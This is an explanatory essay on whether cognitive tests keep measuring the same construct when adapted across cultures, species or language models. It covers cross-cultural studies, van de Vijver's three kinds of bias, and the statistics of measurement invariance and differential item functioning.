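# When a cognitive test is adapted for another kind of mind, does it still measure the same capacity?

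## What must stay the same when a test is adapted

Cognitive tests are sets of tasks psychologists use to measure mental capacities such as memory, reasoning and self-control. Researchers in Europe and North America wrote most of the well-known ones for people in their own societies, specifically adults who could read and children who were in school or soon would be. Other researchers have since given these tests to people in other cultures, to apes and birds, and lately to AI models that receive the test as text or images. They rarely use the original unchanged. They may translate the instructions, replace a picture of a snowman with something the children have seen, or let a bird answer by pecking a screen where a person would speak. Any of these changes can alter what the score measures.

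Psychologists have worked on this problem longest with human cultures, and a case from Liberia shows how it arises. Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *The cultural construction of "executive function"*, describe an experiment that Michael Cole and John Gay ran with Kpelle farmers who had never been to school. Each farmer was asked to sort a few cards by the shape, colour or number of the figures on them, then to re-sort them by each of the other two features. Everyone understood the task and sorted the cards once. But even with unlimited time and explanation, 35% never sorted them a second way, and 84% never sorted them a third way. Children in the schooled populations that psychologists usually study can do this by about the age of five.

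Re-sorting cards probably takes something besides mental flexibility, something that schooled five-year-olds have picked up and Kpelle farmers never needed. If the task measured only flexibility, the results would mean that many Kpelle adults, who ran farms and households without trouble, were less flexible than a British five-year-old, which is hard to believe.

### Constructs, performance and competence

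A *construct* is an unobserved capacity or trait that psychologists want a test to measure. One example is working memory, the ability to hold and use a little information for a short time. A tester sees a child repeat four words and miss the fifth, and infers the child's working memory capacity from that performance. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports such an inference from the score to the construct. It applies to a particular interpretation of the score for a particular group of people, not to the test itself. For example, an English vocabulary test may be decent evidence of verbal ability in Leeds, but in Lima it may mostly show who has studied English.

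A test has *construct equivalence* when it, or an adapted version of it, measures the same construct in two kinds of test-taker. The construct must stay the same, but the wording, pictures and way of answering can change. Sometimes they have to, because identical materials can measure different things in different people.

*Performance* is what a test-taker does on a task, and *competence* is the underlying capacity. Noam Chomsky drew this distinction for language in the 1960s. A speaker who loses track of a long sentence, for example, can still know the grammar. Psychologists now apply the distinction more widely. Performance can understate competence, as when a child fails a memory test because she is shy of the tester, or overstate it, as when she passes a reasoning test because she has seen the answer.

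Much of the trouble comes from *auxiliary demands*, the things a task requires besides the capacity of interest. To repeat a list of words, a child must hear it, know the words, and be willing to recite for a stranger. Test designers usually try to remove these demands by making the task as bare as they can, with plain shapes and made-up rules. Richland and Zhao (2023), in *Measuring the building blocks of everyday cognition*, argue that this adds another demand. A child given a task without context has to reason with abstract rules that serve no practical purpose, and children get much of their practice at this in school.

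### Two accounts of validity

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the classic account of how to show that a test score reflects a construct. An airline can check a selection test for pilots by seeing who later flies well, but traits like anxiety have no such outside measure. Cronbach and Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a web of predicted relations, which they called a *nomological network*. These relations can link the construct to other constructs or to things we can observe, but at least some must involve observations. For instance, a theory of working memory might predict that people with more of it will repeat longer lists backwards and do better at mental arithmetic, and that scores will rise through childhood. A test counts as a working memory test if its scores fit the network's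 predictions.

A failed prediction has at least three possible explanations: the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experimenter may have run the study badly. Adapting a test makes the failure harder to interpret, because some links in the network hold only in certain settings. For example, working memory cannot be linked to marks in arithmetic where nobody teaches arithmetic, so the absence of that link there is weak evidence that the test has stopped measuring working memory.

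Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden rejected the network account in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). On their view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations cannot establish either condition. Children's shoe size, for example, rises with age and school year and correlates with reading scores, as a vocabulary test should, but differences in vocabulary do not cause differences in shoe size. On this account, validating a test requires a theory of how the test-taker gets from the question to the answer, in which the capacity plays a causal part.

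Someone on Cronbach and Meehl's side could reply that a proper network would expose the shoe-size test. They also counted experiments and studies of how people reach their answers as evidence, and an experiment that taught children new words would not change their shoe size. In practice, the two camps gather much of the same data. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, lists the usual kinds: whether the items cover the construct, how respondents arrive at their answers, how the items relate to each other, how scores relate to other measures, and what follows from using the scores. The camps disagree about what this evidence shows. For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct is justified if it fits its network well. For Borsboom and colleagues, it also matters whether something real in the test-taker produced the score, and a good fit with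 the network can still be misleading about that.

The causal account also exposes a trap in group comparisons. Suppose that among English children, differences in how well they perceive patterns cause most of the differences in their scores on a drawing test, and suppose the same holds among Zambian children. The gap between the two groups' averages could still come entirely from practice with pencils. A test can be valid inside each group and useless for comparing them. (The statistical condition that rules this out is *measurement invariance*: test-takers with the same level of the construct have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Lin asks for a strict form of it before anyone compares the scores of people and language models directly.)

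### Three kinds of bias

In cross-cultural psychology, *bias* is anything that causes differences in scores not to match differences in the construct being measured. From the 1990s on, the psychologist Fons van de Vijver, working with Kwok Leung and others, divided bias into three types according to its source. *Item bias* comes from individual questions. *Method bias* comes from how the test is given, including the materials, the tester and the response format, or from irrelevant differences between the samples. *Construct bias* arises when the construct differs between groups or is expressed in different behaviour. For example, filial piety covers more duties towards one's parents in China than in the West, so a questionnaire from the United States leaves some of them out.

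Item bias is the easiest kind of bias to picture. Ronald Hambleton, an American specialist in testing, described a multiple-choice question about where a bird with webbed feet is most likely to live. The Swedish version translated "webbed feet" with a word that means "swimming feet", which gives away the answer. Swedish pupils could do better on that question without knowing more about birds. One biased item does little harm in a long test, and a tester who finds it can drop it.

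#### Copying patterns in wire and on paper

Method bias affects all the items at once, so dropping one item does not remove it. The psychologist Robert Serpell gave the classic demonstration in *How Specific Are Perceptual Skills?* (1979). Earlier studies had found that African children did worse than European children at copying patterns, and some psychologists put this down to a general weakness in perception. Serpell had Zambian and English children copy patterns by drawing with pencil on paper, bending wire, modelling clay, and imitating hand positions. The English children had spent far more time with pencil and paper, while many Zambian children made toys, such as cars, out of scrap wire.

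The English children did better on the paper version of the test, the Zambian children did better on the wire version, and the two groups did about equally well on the clay and hand-position versions.

A general weakness in perception should have lowered the Zambian children's scores in every medium, but they did better than the English children in wire. This crossover shows that a tester using only pencils would have found an English advantage, a tester using only wire would have found a Zambian one, and both would have been partly measuring practice with the material. The similar scores in clay suggest that the two groups perceive patterns equally well, assuming neither had more practice with clay, but the crossover alone does not show this.

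#### Waiting for marshmallows and for gifts

Serpell's solution was to vary the medium. Yanaoka, Michaelson and Guild (2022), in *Cultures Crossing*, varied the reward, which seems even more trivial, and their result is harder to classify. They used the "marshmallow task", in which a child can have one treat now or two if she waits for the experimenter to come back. Psychologists have long used waiting time to measure self-control, and it predicts later academic success and health, though researchers dispute how strongly.

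Yanaoka and colleagues randomly assigned 80 children in Japan and 58 in the United States, all four or five years old, to wait up to fifteen minutes for either marshmallows or small gift-wrapped boxes with a toy inside. Before the study, they registered a prediction that the Japanese children would wait longer for the food and the American children longer for the gifts. Japanese children learn at home and at school to hold off eating until everyone has food and the table has said *itadakimasu* together. American children get more practice waiting to open presents, which sit under a tree for days or stay wrapped until the end of a party.

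| | Median wait for food | Median wait for a gift |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 15.00 minutes (the maximum) | 4.62 minutes |
| United States | 3.66 minutes | 14.54 minutes |

A test using only marshmallows would have made the Japanese children seem to have at least four times the self-control of the Americans, while one using only gifts would have made the Americans seem to have about three times as much as the Japanese. The interaction between country and reward was statistically significant (p = .002), though the effect of reward among the American children alone only just reached significance (p = .049). Unfamiliar food does not explain the pattern, because every Japanese child had eaten a marshmallow before and children in the two countries said they liked them about equally.

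If the two rewards are treated as two items in a self-control test, this is item bias, because each item is easier for one group. Yanaoka and colleagues suspect that the task also draws on different processes depending on the child and the reward. Japanese children whose parents reported stronger habits of waiting to eat waited longer for food (a correlation of .57), but these habits did not reliably predict how long they waited for gifts. Parents' ratings of Japanese children's inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse, predicted waiting for the gift but not for the marshmallow. If they are right, a Japanese child who sits in front of a marshmallow for fifteen minutes may be following a habit of waiting before eating and hardly resisting an impulse at all.

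That would make it construct bias, since the same score would reflect habit in one group and self-control in the other. The evidence for this explanation is weaker. A correlation that is significant in one condition and not in another does not show that the two correlations differ, and the direct tests of whether these relations changed with both culture and reward were not significant. No one measured the children's habits of waiting for gifts, either. The crossover in waiting times is well supported, but the explanation for it, though plausible, needs to be tested in a larger sample.

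#### Executive function with and without school

The card-sorting task from Liberia is one of a family of tasks that psychologists use to measure *executive function*, the mental processes by which people control their own attention and behaviour. Theorists usually divide it into working memory, inhibition, and shifting between rules. Textbooks treat executive function as a universal human capacity, and some countries use these tasks in national assessments of young children. Almost all of the data come from places where everyone goes to school, so Kroupin and colleagues studied children in places where not everyone does.

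The study included 283 children and teenagers, aged 3 to 18, in four groups. One group lived in Britain, and another was Tsimane, from lowland Bolivia, where children attend school but often share no language with the teacher. The other two came from the same closely related peoples in the Kunene region, on the border of Namibia and Angola, but one attended good schools and the other attended none. The comparison between the two Kunene groups is the most informative because much of the surrounding culture is the same.

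In the Dimensional Change Card Sort, the leading task for young children, a child sorts cards by one feature, such as colour, and then has to switch to another, such as shape. Three-year-olds in Western samples mostly keep using the old rule, while five-year-olds mostly switch.

| Group | Children (mean age) | Odds of switching, compared with Britain | Still not switching after age ten |
|---|---|---|---|
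| Britain | 76 (7.7) | – | none |
| Kunene, good schools | 70 (11.7) | 7.9 times lower | 1 of 41 |
| Tsimane, limited schooling | 73 (10.6) | 42.9 times lower | 6 of 31 |
| Kunene, no school | 64 (9.7) | 61.4 times lower | 7 of 20 |

The odds are the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching, with age and sex held constant. They make the gaps look larger than the plain percentages do, but the last column shows a large gap even without them. About a third of the unschooled children over ten did not switch, while nearly all British children do at five.

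The other tasks showed the same pattern. When the children had to repeat a list of words, 27 of the 76 British children managed more than four, against 7 of the 207 in the other three groups together, although the British children were the youngest. Four items is roughly the limit of human working memory for people who do not rehearse, so the British advantage may come from rehearsing. In a game where the child has to make a fist when the tester shows an open palm, and vice versa, the unschooled Kunene children made the correct gesture less often than any other group. British children named about 13 to 15 more animals or foods in two minutes than the others did, though Kroupin and colleagues point out that school may teach more of those words. Most of the children without good schooling did not repeat even two words in reverse order, despite up to four rounds of instructions with examples.

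Kroupin and colleagues conclude that the standard tasks mix universal capacities for control with skills that children acquire in particular cultures, especially school culture. They consider whether hardship or poor nutrition had held back the children's brain development, but do not find this credible as a full explanation. Ten-year-olds in rural Kunene herd livestock, mind younger siblings and fetch food and firewood, which are more demanding tasks than British five-year-olds are expected to do. That argument is persuasive against a general deficit, but it leaves open how much of the gap school produced, because the children were not randomly assigned to schools and the British families were volunteers at a university science event. Kroupin and colleagues acknowledge that the causal role of schooling remains to be confirmed.

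Specialists disagree about which of van de Vijver's biases this is. Mazzaferro, Obradović and colleagues (2026), in *The case for contextually grounded executive function measurement*, treat the results as another case of misaligned tasks failing to capture how children use executive functions. In van de Vijver's terms this is method bias, because the children have the capacity but the tasks don't detect it. Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Mazzaferro et al. and Niebaum*, answer that they had already dealt with wording and comprehension, and that calling the remaining difference a measurement failure discards a finding. If regulating one's attention partly consists of skills that a culture passes on, then the ability to follow arbitrary rules may be a part of executive function that school builds, and the construct itself would differ between the groups. They cite another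 commentator, Jesse Niebaum, who found in the same data that scores on these tasks correlated with scores in maths and reading.

Niebaum's correlation supports the view that the tasks measure something useful, but it doesn't show which of the two positions is right, because a test of school-like skills would predict school results whether or not those skills deserve the name "executive function". The comprehension checks don't fully settle the question either. A child who sorts by colour when asked can follow a sorting rule, but she may not see a stranger's sudden change of rule as a reason to drop the old one. *Principles for Adapting Assessments of Executive Function across Cultural Contexts* (Jukes, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) lists a child's willingness to be silly, to be wrong, or to do the opposite of what an adult does among the cultural preferences that can distort these tests. The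 fist-and-palm game depends on this willingness, because children must make the opposite gesture to the adult's.

Both sides could accept that the scores do not support ranking these four groups on a common capacity for self-control. They disagree about how to define the construct, and more testing with the same tasks will not settle that. Borsboom's two conditions help show why. If "executive function" refers to one capacity that all people have, then something else caused much of the difference between the groups. If it refers to whatever produces good scores on the standard tasks, then the tasks measure it well enough, but it is not universal.

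### What test adapters do about bias

Most routine work in test adaptation addresses item bias and the simpler kinds of method bias. The oldest tool is *back-translation*. One translator translates the test into the new language, a second who has not seen the original translates it back, and the team compares the result with the original for lost or altered meaning. This catches obvious mistakes, but it would probably have missed the webbed feet, because a translator who saw the Swedish word would naturally write "webbed feet" again. Back-translation also favors stiff, literal versions, because they translate back closely even when they read badly.

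So adapters add a panel of reviewers and a trial run. *Executive functioning and reading achievement in school*, a study of Brazilian children whom teachers had rated as poor readers, describes a typical sequence. A Brazilian team member fluent in English translated the instructions of published English tests. Five independent bilingual assessors revised the translation against the English and kept the best of each revision. The team then tried the measures on Brazilian children, and the panel reworked the items that caused problems.

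A trial run shows that an item goes wrong, but not always why. To find out, adapters interview people, asking them to put a question in their own words or to say what they were thinking as they answered. An interviewer might ask a child why she kept sorting by colour. "I forgot" and "you told me colour" would be scored as the same error, but only the first has much to do with mental flexibility.

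The International Test Commission, a body of psychological associations, test publishers and researchers, has gathered such practices into its *Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests*. The second edition (2017) contains eighteen guidelines, which range from the decision to adapt a test through administration and scoring to documentation. Under the guidelines, adapters should judge before translating whether the construct overlaps enough in the two populations for their purpose. After translating, they should collect data in both populations, because two versions that experts agree look alike may still work differently.

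The early judgement about the construct is the hard one, and careful wording cannot replace it. In their reply, Kroupin and colleagues distinguish between *instrumental alignment*, meaning translation, adapted wording and familiar examples, and *special alignment*, which fits the whole task to circumstances familiar to the children. Jukes and colleagues favour going beyond the wording, arguing that children who feel uncomfortable or do not fully engage will give unrepresentative results. Obradović, a co-author of both the Jukes and the Mazzaferro papers, has since led the work on a set of items that testers can adapt to local conditions. *Executive Function from Observation and Reflection Tool (EFFORT)* (Obradović, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports the set's validation in seven countries.

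Kroupin and colleagues (2025) use a thought experiment to caution against putting too much faith in fitting the task to the child. A Himba psychologist from Kunene regards cattle-herding as a basic test of attention, since a herder has to keep track of the herd, its stragglers, the terrain and any predators all day. Children in Boston do very badly at it. To be culturally sensitive, she builds a herding video game, and they improve a great deal. The game removes some unfair demands, such as dealing with live goats, but it still measures a kind of day-long, spread-out attention that a Boston childhood rarely requires. She has not yet asked whether that was the right thing to measure in Boston.

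An adapter can also simplify a task too much. Simplifying it until everyone passes may remove the need for the capacity along with the obstacles to showing it. For example, if a tester prompts the child with the new rule before every card, more children will sort correctly, but the test may no longer require them to switch rules on their own. Higher scores after adaptation could therefore mean either that the old version hid a competence or that the new version no longer requires it.

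### Test-taker, task and channel

An adaptation can change who takes the test, what the task requires, or the channel through which the task is presented. Kroupin and colleagues changed the test-takers but kept the standard tasks much as other psychologists use them, so their results are evidence about those tasks. Yanaoka and colleagues changed one detail of the task, the reward, in both countries, which let them see that its effect differed between the two.

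A 1971 experiment by Jan Deręgowski and Serpell changed only the channel. Scottish and Zambian children sorted toy animals and vehicles into groups, then sorted photographs of the same toys. The two groups did equally well with the toys, but the Scottish children did better with the photographs. Sorting the photographs required the children to read a flat picture first, and the Scottish children had seen more pictures. A researcher who had used only the photographs could easily have reported a difference in the ability to classify.

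Each of these studies kept at least one of the three fixed while another varied. This was possible because the test-takers were all children who could see, use their hands and understand a request. Giving the card-sorting task to a language model, an AI system trained to predict and produce text, changes all three at once. The model has had no childhood and no schooling in the ordinary sense. The cards become written descriptions, so there is no half-sorted pile on the table to draw the test-taker back to the old rule, and the previous answers stay in view as text. Whether the model's score matches a five-year-old's or differs from it, the score alone can't show how much each of the three contributed.

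## Testing statistically whether scores mean the same in two groups

Psychologists can often learn more from the answers to individual items than from a total score. If Swedish pupils know more about animals than American pupils do, they should do a little better on every question about animals. If they do better only on the question about the bird with webbed feet, the translation is the likelier cause. Psychometricians, who study the statistics of psychological tests, have turned this reasoning into formal methods built around measurement invariance. The standard definition comes from the psychologist William Meredith, in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance* (1993):

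F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

X is the observed score, ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the test-taker's level of the construct, g is the group, F is the distribution of scores, and the vertical bar means "given". In words, once we know someone's level of the construct, their group does not help us predict their score.

The definition allows the groups to differ greatly in ability. Dutch people are taller on average than Peruvians, so an accurate tape measure will give them a higher average reading. Invariance requires only that a Dutch person and a Peruvian of the same height get the same reading, apart from random error. But researchers can't observe working memory directly, as they can height, so they need a model of how it produces the test answers.

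### How a biased item shifts a score

The usual model for an item is:

X = α + λξ + ε

Here α (alpha), the *intercept*, is the average score on the item among people whose level of the construct is zero. By convention, zero is the average of one of the groups. λ (lambda), the *loading*, is how many points the expected score rises when the construct rises by one unit. ε (epsilon), the *residual*, covers everything else that affects the answer, such as luck or a lapse of attention. Each item has its own α, λ and ε, but all the items depend on the same ξ, so people who do well on one tend to do well on the others.

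Suppose a test has four items, each worth up to five points. In group A, every item has a baseline of 2 and a loading of 0.5, so someone one standard deviation above average in ability scores half a point more on each item. Group B has the same average ability and the same loadings, but its baseline for item 4 is 2.5, perhaps because the translation gives a hint.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Mean score |
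|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.000 |
| Group B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.125 |

Group B's mean score is 0.125 points higher, although the groups are equally able. Since half a point corresponds to one standard deviation of ability, a researcher who trusted the mean scores would conclude that group B was a quarter of a standard deviation more able, or nearly four points on an IQ scale. The same hint could also hide a real difference, because the groups would get the same mean score if group B were a quarter of a standard deviation less able than group A.

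Correlations between the items do not reveal the problem. If everyone in group B gets an extra half point on item 4, the differences between their scores on that item stay the same, so it correlates with the other items exactly as before. In the model, the covariance between two items (how far they rise and fall together) is the product of their loadings and the variance of ξ, so it does not depend on the intercepts.

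Many researchers believed that equal loadings were enough to establish invariance. Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, showed that researchers may overlook bias unless they also test whether the intercepts are equal, and illustrated this with the IQ scores of minorities.

### Four levels of invariance

Researchers usually test for invariance in steps, each of which adds a condition to the previous ones.

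| Level | What must be the same in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items depend on which construct | The structure of the test |
| Metric | Also the loadings (λ) | How much the construct varies, and how it relates to other constructs |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts (α) | Average levels of the construct |
| Strict | Also the variances of the residuals (ε) | The full distribution of observed scores |

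Configural invariance fails if, for example, repeating words forwards and repeating them backwards draw on one ability in schooled children but on two separate abilities in unschooled children. The two groups then have no common construct to compare.

A loading is the number of points by which a test score changes for each unit of change in the construct. If an increase of one standard deviation in memory adds half a point in group A and a fifth of a point in group B, the same improvement in memory will look smaller in group B. This is why *Societal individualism–collectivism and uncertainty avoidance as cultural moderators*, a study of stress at work across cultures, requires metric invariance before comparing relationships between variables and scalar invariance before comparing means.

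Metric invariance does not make every correlation comparable, though. Suppose a researcher compares how fast memory declines with age in two countries, and one of the word lists used in the first country contains the names of old coins. Older people there will find that list easier for a reason unrelated to memory. The comparison would then be wrong even if the loadings were equal in both countries.

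Scalar invariance ensures that people with the same level of the construct get the same score on average. Meredith's definition requires the whole distribution of their scores to match, including the scatter around that average. If one group takes the test in a noisy classroom, its scores may be right on average but more erratic, and more of its members will clear a very high cut-off by luck. Strict invariance rules out this difference in scatter and, if the residuals are normally distributed, fully satisfies Meredith's definition.

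### How researchers judge the fit

The standard technique is *multi-group confirmatory factor analysis*. A researcher specifies which items depend on which construct, and a program finds the loadings, intercepts and other values that best reproduce the data in both groups. The researcher then runs the program again with the loadings forced to be equal in both groups, and again with the intercepts forced to be equal too. Each restriction limits the values the program can choose, so the match to the data gets worse or stays the same. The researcher has to decide how much worse it can get before rejecting the restriction.

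In the four-item example, a model with intercepts forced to be equal treats group B's higher score as higher ability, so it predicts a lead of about 0.125 points on every item. The real leads are 0, 0, 0 and 0.5, and this mismatch is a sign that the intercepts differ between the groups.

A chi-square test shows whether a mismatch is larger than chance would produce. But in large samples even trivial differences are statistically significant, so most researchers rely on two other measures. The *comparative fit index* (CFI) shows how much better the model fits the data than one in which the items are unrelated, and its best value is 1. The *root mean square error of approximation* (RMSEA) is roughly the misfit relative to the model's simplicity, and lower is better. Researchers usually accept a restriction if adding it lowers the CFI by no more than 0.010 and raises the RMSEA by no more than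 0.015.

These cut-offs are conventions. *Measurement invariance of the satisfaction with leisure satisfaction scale* gives them for samples of more than 300 people. It also notes that some researchers consider the change in CFI sufficient, while others want further indices. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*, a study of a questionnaire about five-year-olds, states that there is no consensus on the best indices or cut-offs.

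Questions can also pass a test of invariance when the underlying model fits the data poorly. In *Anger and Anxiety as Sequential Predictors of Fatigue*, researchers gave 3,475 people the same questions about anger on two occasions to check whether they worked the same way both times. Forcing the loadings to be equal made the fit significantly worse by the chi-square test, but the CFI fell only from 0.854 to 0.853. Forcing the intercepts to be equal lowered it to 0.850. Both drops in CFI were small enough for the questions to pass by the usual rule.

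But the model fitted badly even without restrictions. Its CFI was 0.854 and its RMSEA was 0.206, whereas *Societal individualism–collectivism and uncertainty avoidance as cultural moderators* requires a CFI of at least 0.90 and an RMSEA of at most 0.08 for configural invariance. Adding the restrictions made the fit only slightly worse, but that does not show that the anger questions measured a single construct on either occasion.

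### Differential item functioning

Many cognitive items have only right and wrong answers. A straight-line model suits them poorly, because it would eventually give very able people more than a 100% chance of success. *Item response theory* uses an S-shaped curve instead:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability of a right answer, and θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, which plays the same role as ξ. The *difficulty*, b, is the ability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The *discrimination*, a, determines how steeply that chance rises around b. Discrimination corresponds to the loading in the earlier model, and difficulty corresponds to the intercept.

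An item shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) if people of equal ability are less likely to answer it correctly in one group than in another. Suppose a is 1 in both groups, but b is 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. A person with θ = 0 then has a 0.50 chance of success in the first group and a 0.27 chance in the second.

| Ability (θ) | a = 1, b = 0 | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 2, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
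| −2 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.98 |

Raising the difficulty from 0 to 1 lowers the chance of success at every level of ability, which psychometricians call *uniform* DIF. Raising the discrimination from 1 to 2 lowers the chance of success for weak test-takers and raises it for strong ones, which is called *non-uniform* DIF. These opposite effects can cancel out across a whole group, and a researcher who looks only at the overall pass rate will then miss them.

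The Mantel–Haenszel procedure, the oldest common method for finding DIF, sorts test-takers into bands by total score and compares the two groups within each band. Suppose that in the low band, 40 of 100 English pupils and 25 of 100 Zambian pupils get an item right. The odds of success are 40 to 60 for the English pupils and 25 to 75 for the Zambian pupils, so the English odds are twice as high. If 80 of 100 English pupils and 60 of 90 Zambian pupils in the high band get it right, the odds are 4 to 1 and 2 to 1, so the English odds are again twice as high. The procedure combines the bands into one odds ratio, here 2, where 1 would mean no DIF. Logistic regression also allows the group difference to change with the total score, so it can detect non-uniform DIF.

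Sorting by total score is essential because a difference in pass rates is not DIF by itself. If one group has more weak readers, a smaller share of its members will pass even a fair reading item.

DIF is not always bias, either. Suppose a mathematics test with one geometry question is given in two countries, one of which teaches far more geometry. Pupils in that country would do better on the question than pupils in the other country with the same total score. But geometry is part of mathematics, so dropping the question would make the test a worse measure of what the pupils know. Someone who understands the subject has to decide whether the cause of the DIF is part of the construct, which the hint in the Swedish word for webbed feet clearly is not.

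### Anchor items

Matching people by total score is circular, because the total includes the items that may work differently in the two groups. Researchers therefore choose *anchor items*, which they assume work the same way in both groups, and use these to put everyone on a common scale. They can then estimate the other items' parameters separately in each group. This analysis assumes only *partial invariance*.

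*Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) uses this approach to compare White respondents with other racial groups. The analysis sets the average level of authoritarianism among White respondents to zero, holds the anchor items equal across groups and lets the other items vary. A second version holds every item equal, to see how much wrongly assuming full invariance would change the results. Anchors make the comparison possible even when full scalar invariance fails, as it often does, but the common scale becomes less accurate the more the anchors themselves work differently across groups.

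In the four-item example, the choice of anchors changes the conclusion. Group B's average lead on items 1 to 4 was 0, 0, 0 and 0.5 points. If items 1 to 3 are the anchors, the groups are equally able and item 4 favours group B. If item 4 is the anchor, group B is one standard deviation more able, and items 1 to 3 are each biased against it by half a point. Both explanations fit the averages exactly and imply the same correlations, so more data on these four items could not show which is right.

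Researchers often start with a matching score based on all the items, remove those that show DIF, and repeat until the results stop changing. This works if most of the items are fair. If Serpell had combined his pattern-copying tasks into one test, with three tasks on paper and one in wire, Zambian children would have done better on the wire task than their total scores predicted. A routine analysis would probably have flagged that task as biased in their favour, and dropping it would have left only tasks that favoured English children.

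Statistical tests of invariance are good at finding an item that behaves differently from the others, but poor at finding method bias, which can affect every item in the same way. Raising all four baselines in group B by half a point has the same effect on the scores as raising the group's ability by one standard deviation. A test taken entirely with pencil and paper could therefore appear to have scalar invariance while measuring practice with pencils as well as perception. Researchers still need experiments like Serpell's to detect this kind of bias.

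### Are people getting more intelligent?

During the twentieth century, average scores on intelligence tests rose in many countries, often by around three IQ points a decade. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it widely. Taken at face value, the rise means that many people who were average in their grandparents' time would seem slow today. Whether intelligence really rose depends partly on whether the tests measured the same thing in both generations.

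In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) used multi-group factor analysis on five data sets to test whether people from different generations with the same underlying abilities would get the same scores. Three of the data sets came from the Netherlands: an adult intelligence test from 1967 and 1999, an aptitude test from 1984 and 1995, and a children's test from 1982 and 1993. Other researchers had already published the remaining two.

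Some of the subtests showed uniform bias between generations. A rise in the underlying abilities would have raised subtest scores in proportion to their loadings, but the scores did not follow that pattern. Something particular to certain subtests had changed, perhaps familiarity with the words or a greater willingness to guess.

Part of the rise may still come from real gains in the underlying abilities, and a person who has become better at one subtest has become better at something. But the total score does not measure how much general intelligence rose. Comparisons between more distant groups also call for caution. Most of these comparisons were between people in the same country, who spoke the same language and were at most 32 years apart, and the scores still did not keep the same meaning.

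### How much invariance is necessary?

Full invariance is rare, especially when researchers compare dozens of countries. Under the textbook rule, researchers should not compare averages without scalar invariance, but following it would require them to abandon much of cross-cultural research. Some methodologists have concluded that the rule is wrong.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, argued that much of the non-invariance in international surveys of people's values arises because survey answers have a fixed top and bottom. If half of a country's respondents agree with a statement, the variance of their answers is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If 95% agree, it is 0.95 × 0.05, or less than 0.05. With so little variation, the item can barely correlate with anything, and its loading usually drops. Two countries can therefore fail a test of invariance simply because their averages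 are far apart, even if everyone understands the question in the same way. Methodologists often treat such a failure as proof that people in different cultures understand the questions differently.

Cognitive tests have the same problem when they are too easy. In Kroupin and colleagues' card-sorting task, for instance, every British child over ten switched rules, while some of the unschooled Kunene children did not. Because switching did not vary among the older British children, it could not correlate with anything. The loadings would therefore differ between the two groups whether or not the task drew on different abilities in each.

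Welzel and colleagues also argued that non-invariance does little harm in practice, because the survey measures still relate to other variables as theory predicts. This is the same reasoning as in Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network, used here as a reason to worry less about the individual items.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that checking a measure by its links to other variables already assumes that its scores are comparable. They also rejected the claim that measures of values are *formative*, meaning that the answers make up the construct, as prices make up a cost-of-living index. In the usual *reflective* model, the construct causes the answers.

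In another reply, *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, Ronald Fischer, Ype Poortinga and colleagues used simulations and earlier research on intelligence and response styles to show that results can fit a network of predictions and still be biased. Suppose a theory predicts that reasoning improves with schooling. If schooling makes people more comfortable with tests, their scores will rise as predicted even if their reasoning stays the same.

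Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) answered with a mathematical proof and an empirical illustration of their claim about closed-ended scales in *Against the Mainstream*. The arithmetic weakens the inference that non-invariance means the groups understood the items differently, but it does not support the further claim that the averages are safe to compare. An item that everyone passes gives no evidence that the groups understood it differently, but it also gives little evidence that it measured the same thing in both.

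In 2023, the psychometricians Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke reached a conclusion similar to Welzel's by a different argument. They treat non-invariance as just an interaction between items and groups, meaning that the gap between the groups is larger on some items than on others. Drugs often help some patients more than others, and medical researchers still report an average effect. Robitzsch and Lüdtke think psychologists can likewise report an average gap over a fixed set of items. They accept that researchers must show in other ways that the items are equivalent, such as by checking the translations.

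They are especially critical of partial invariance, the usual remedy. It assumes that a few items have large biases and the rest have none, but in their experience with long cognitive tests, most items deviate a little in one direction or the other. With more than two groups, it can also mean comparing different pairs of groups on different items. For example, researchers might compare Poland with Germany on one set of survey questions and with Austria on another.

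On the four-item test, the two groups score equally if we treat items 1 to 3 as anchors, but group B is a quarter of a standard deviation ahead if we average over all four items. Robitzsch and Lüdtke are right that we cannot choose between these answers on statistical grounds alone, but the answers also describe different things. A quarter of a standard deviation fairly describes the difference in the groups' performance on these four items, including the effect of the hint. Someone who wants to know whether group B has more of the underlying ability should not count the hint. Averages over a fixed set of tasks can support claims about performance without invariance, but claims about competence need some reason, from a statistical test or from knowledge of the tasks, to think that the items work the same way in both groups.

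### What the method requires

All these methods need at least some items that both groups have taken, or other evidence that links the two scales. If children answer questions aloud and pigeons peck at coloured shapes, each group's average score depends on both its ability and the difficulty of its own items. The two can't be separated using the scores alone, even if both tests are called "working memory" tests.

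They also need many test-takers who answer independently of one another. Loadings come from the way scores vary together across individuals, so a study of twelve apes provides very little information about them. Testing each ape a hundred times makes its score more precise, but the sample is still twelve apes. Similarly, running one language model many times does not increase the number of independent test-takers.

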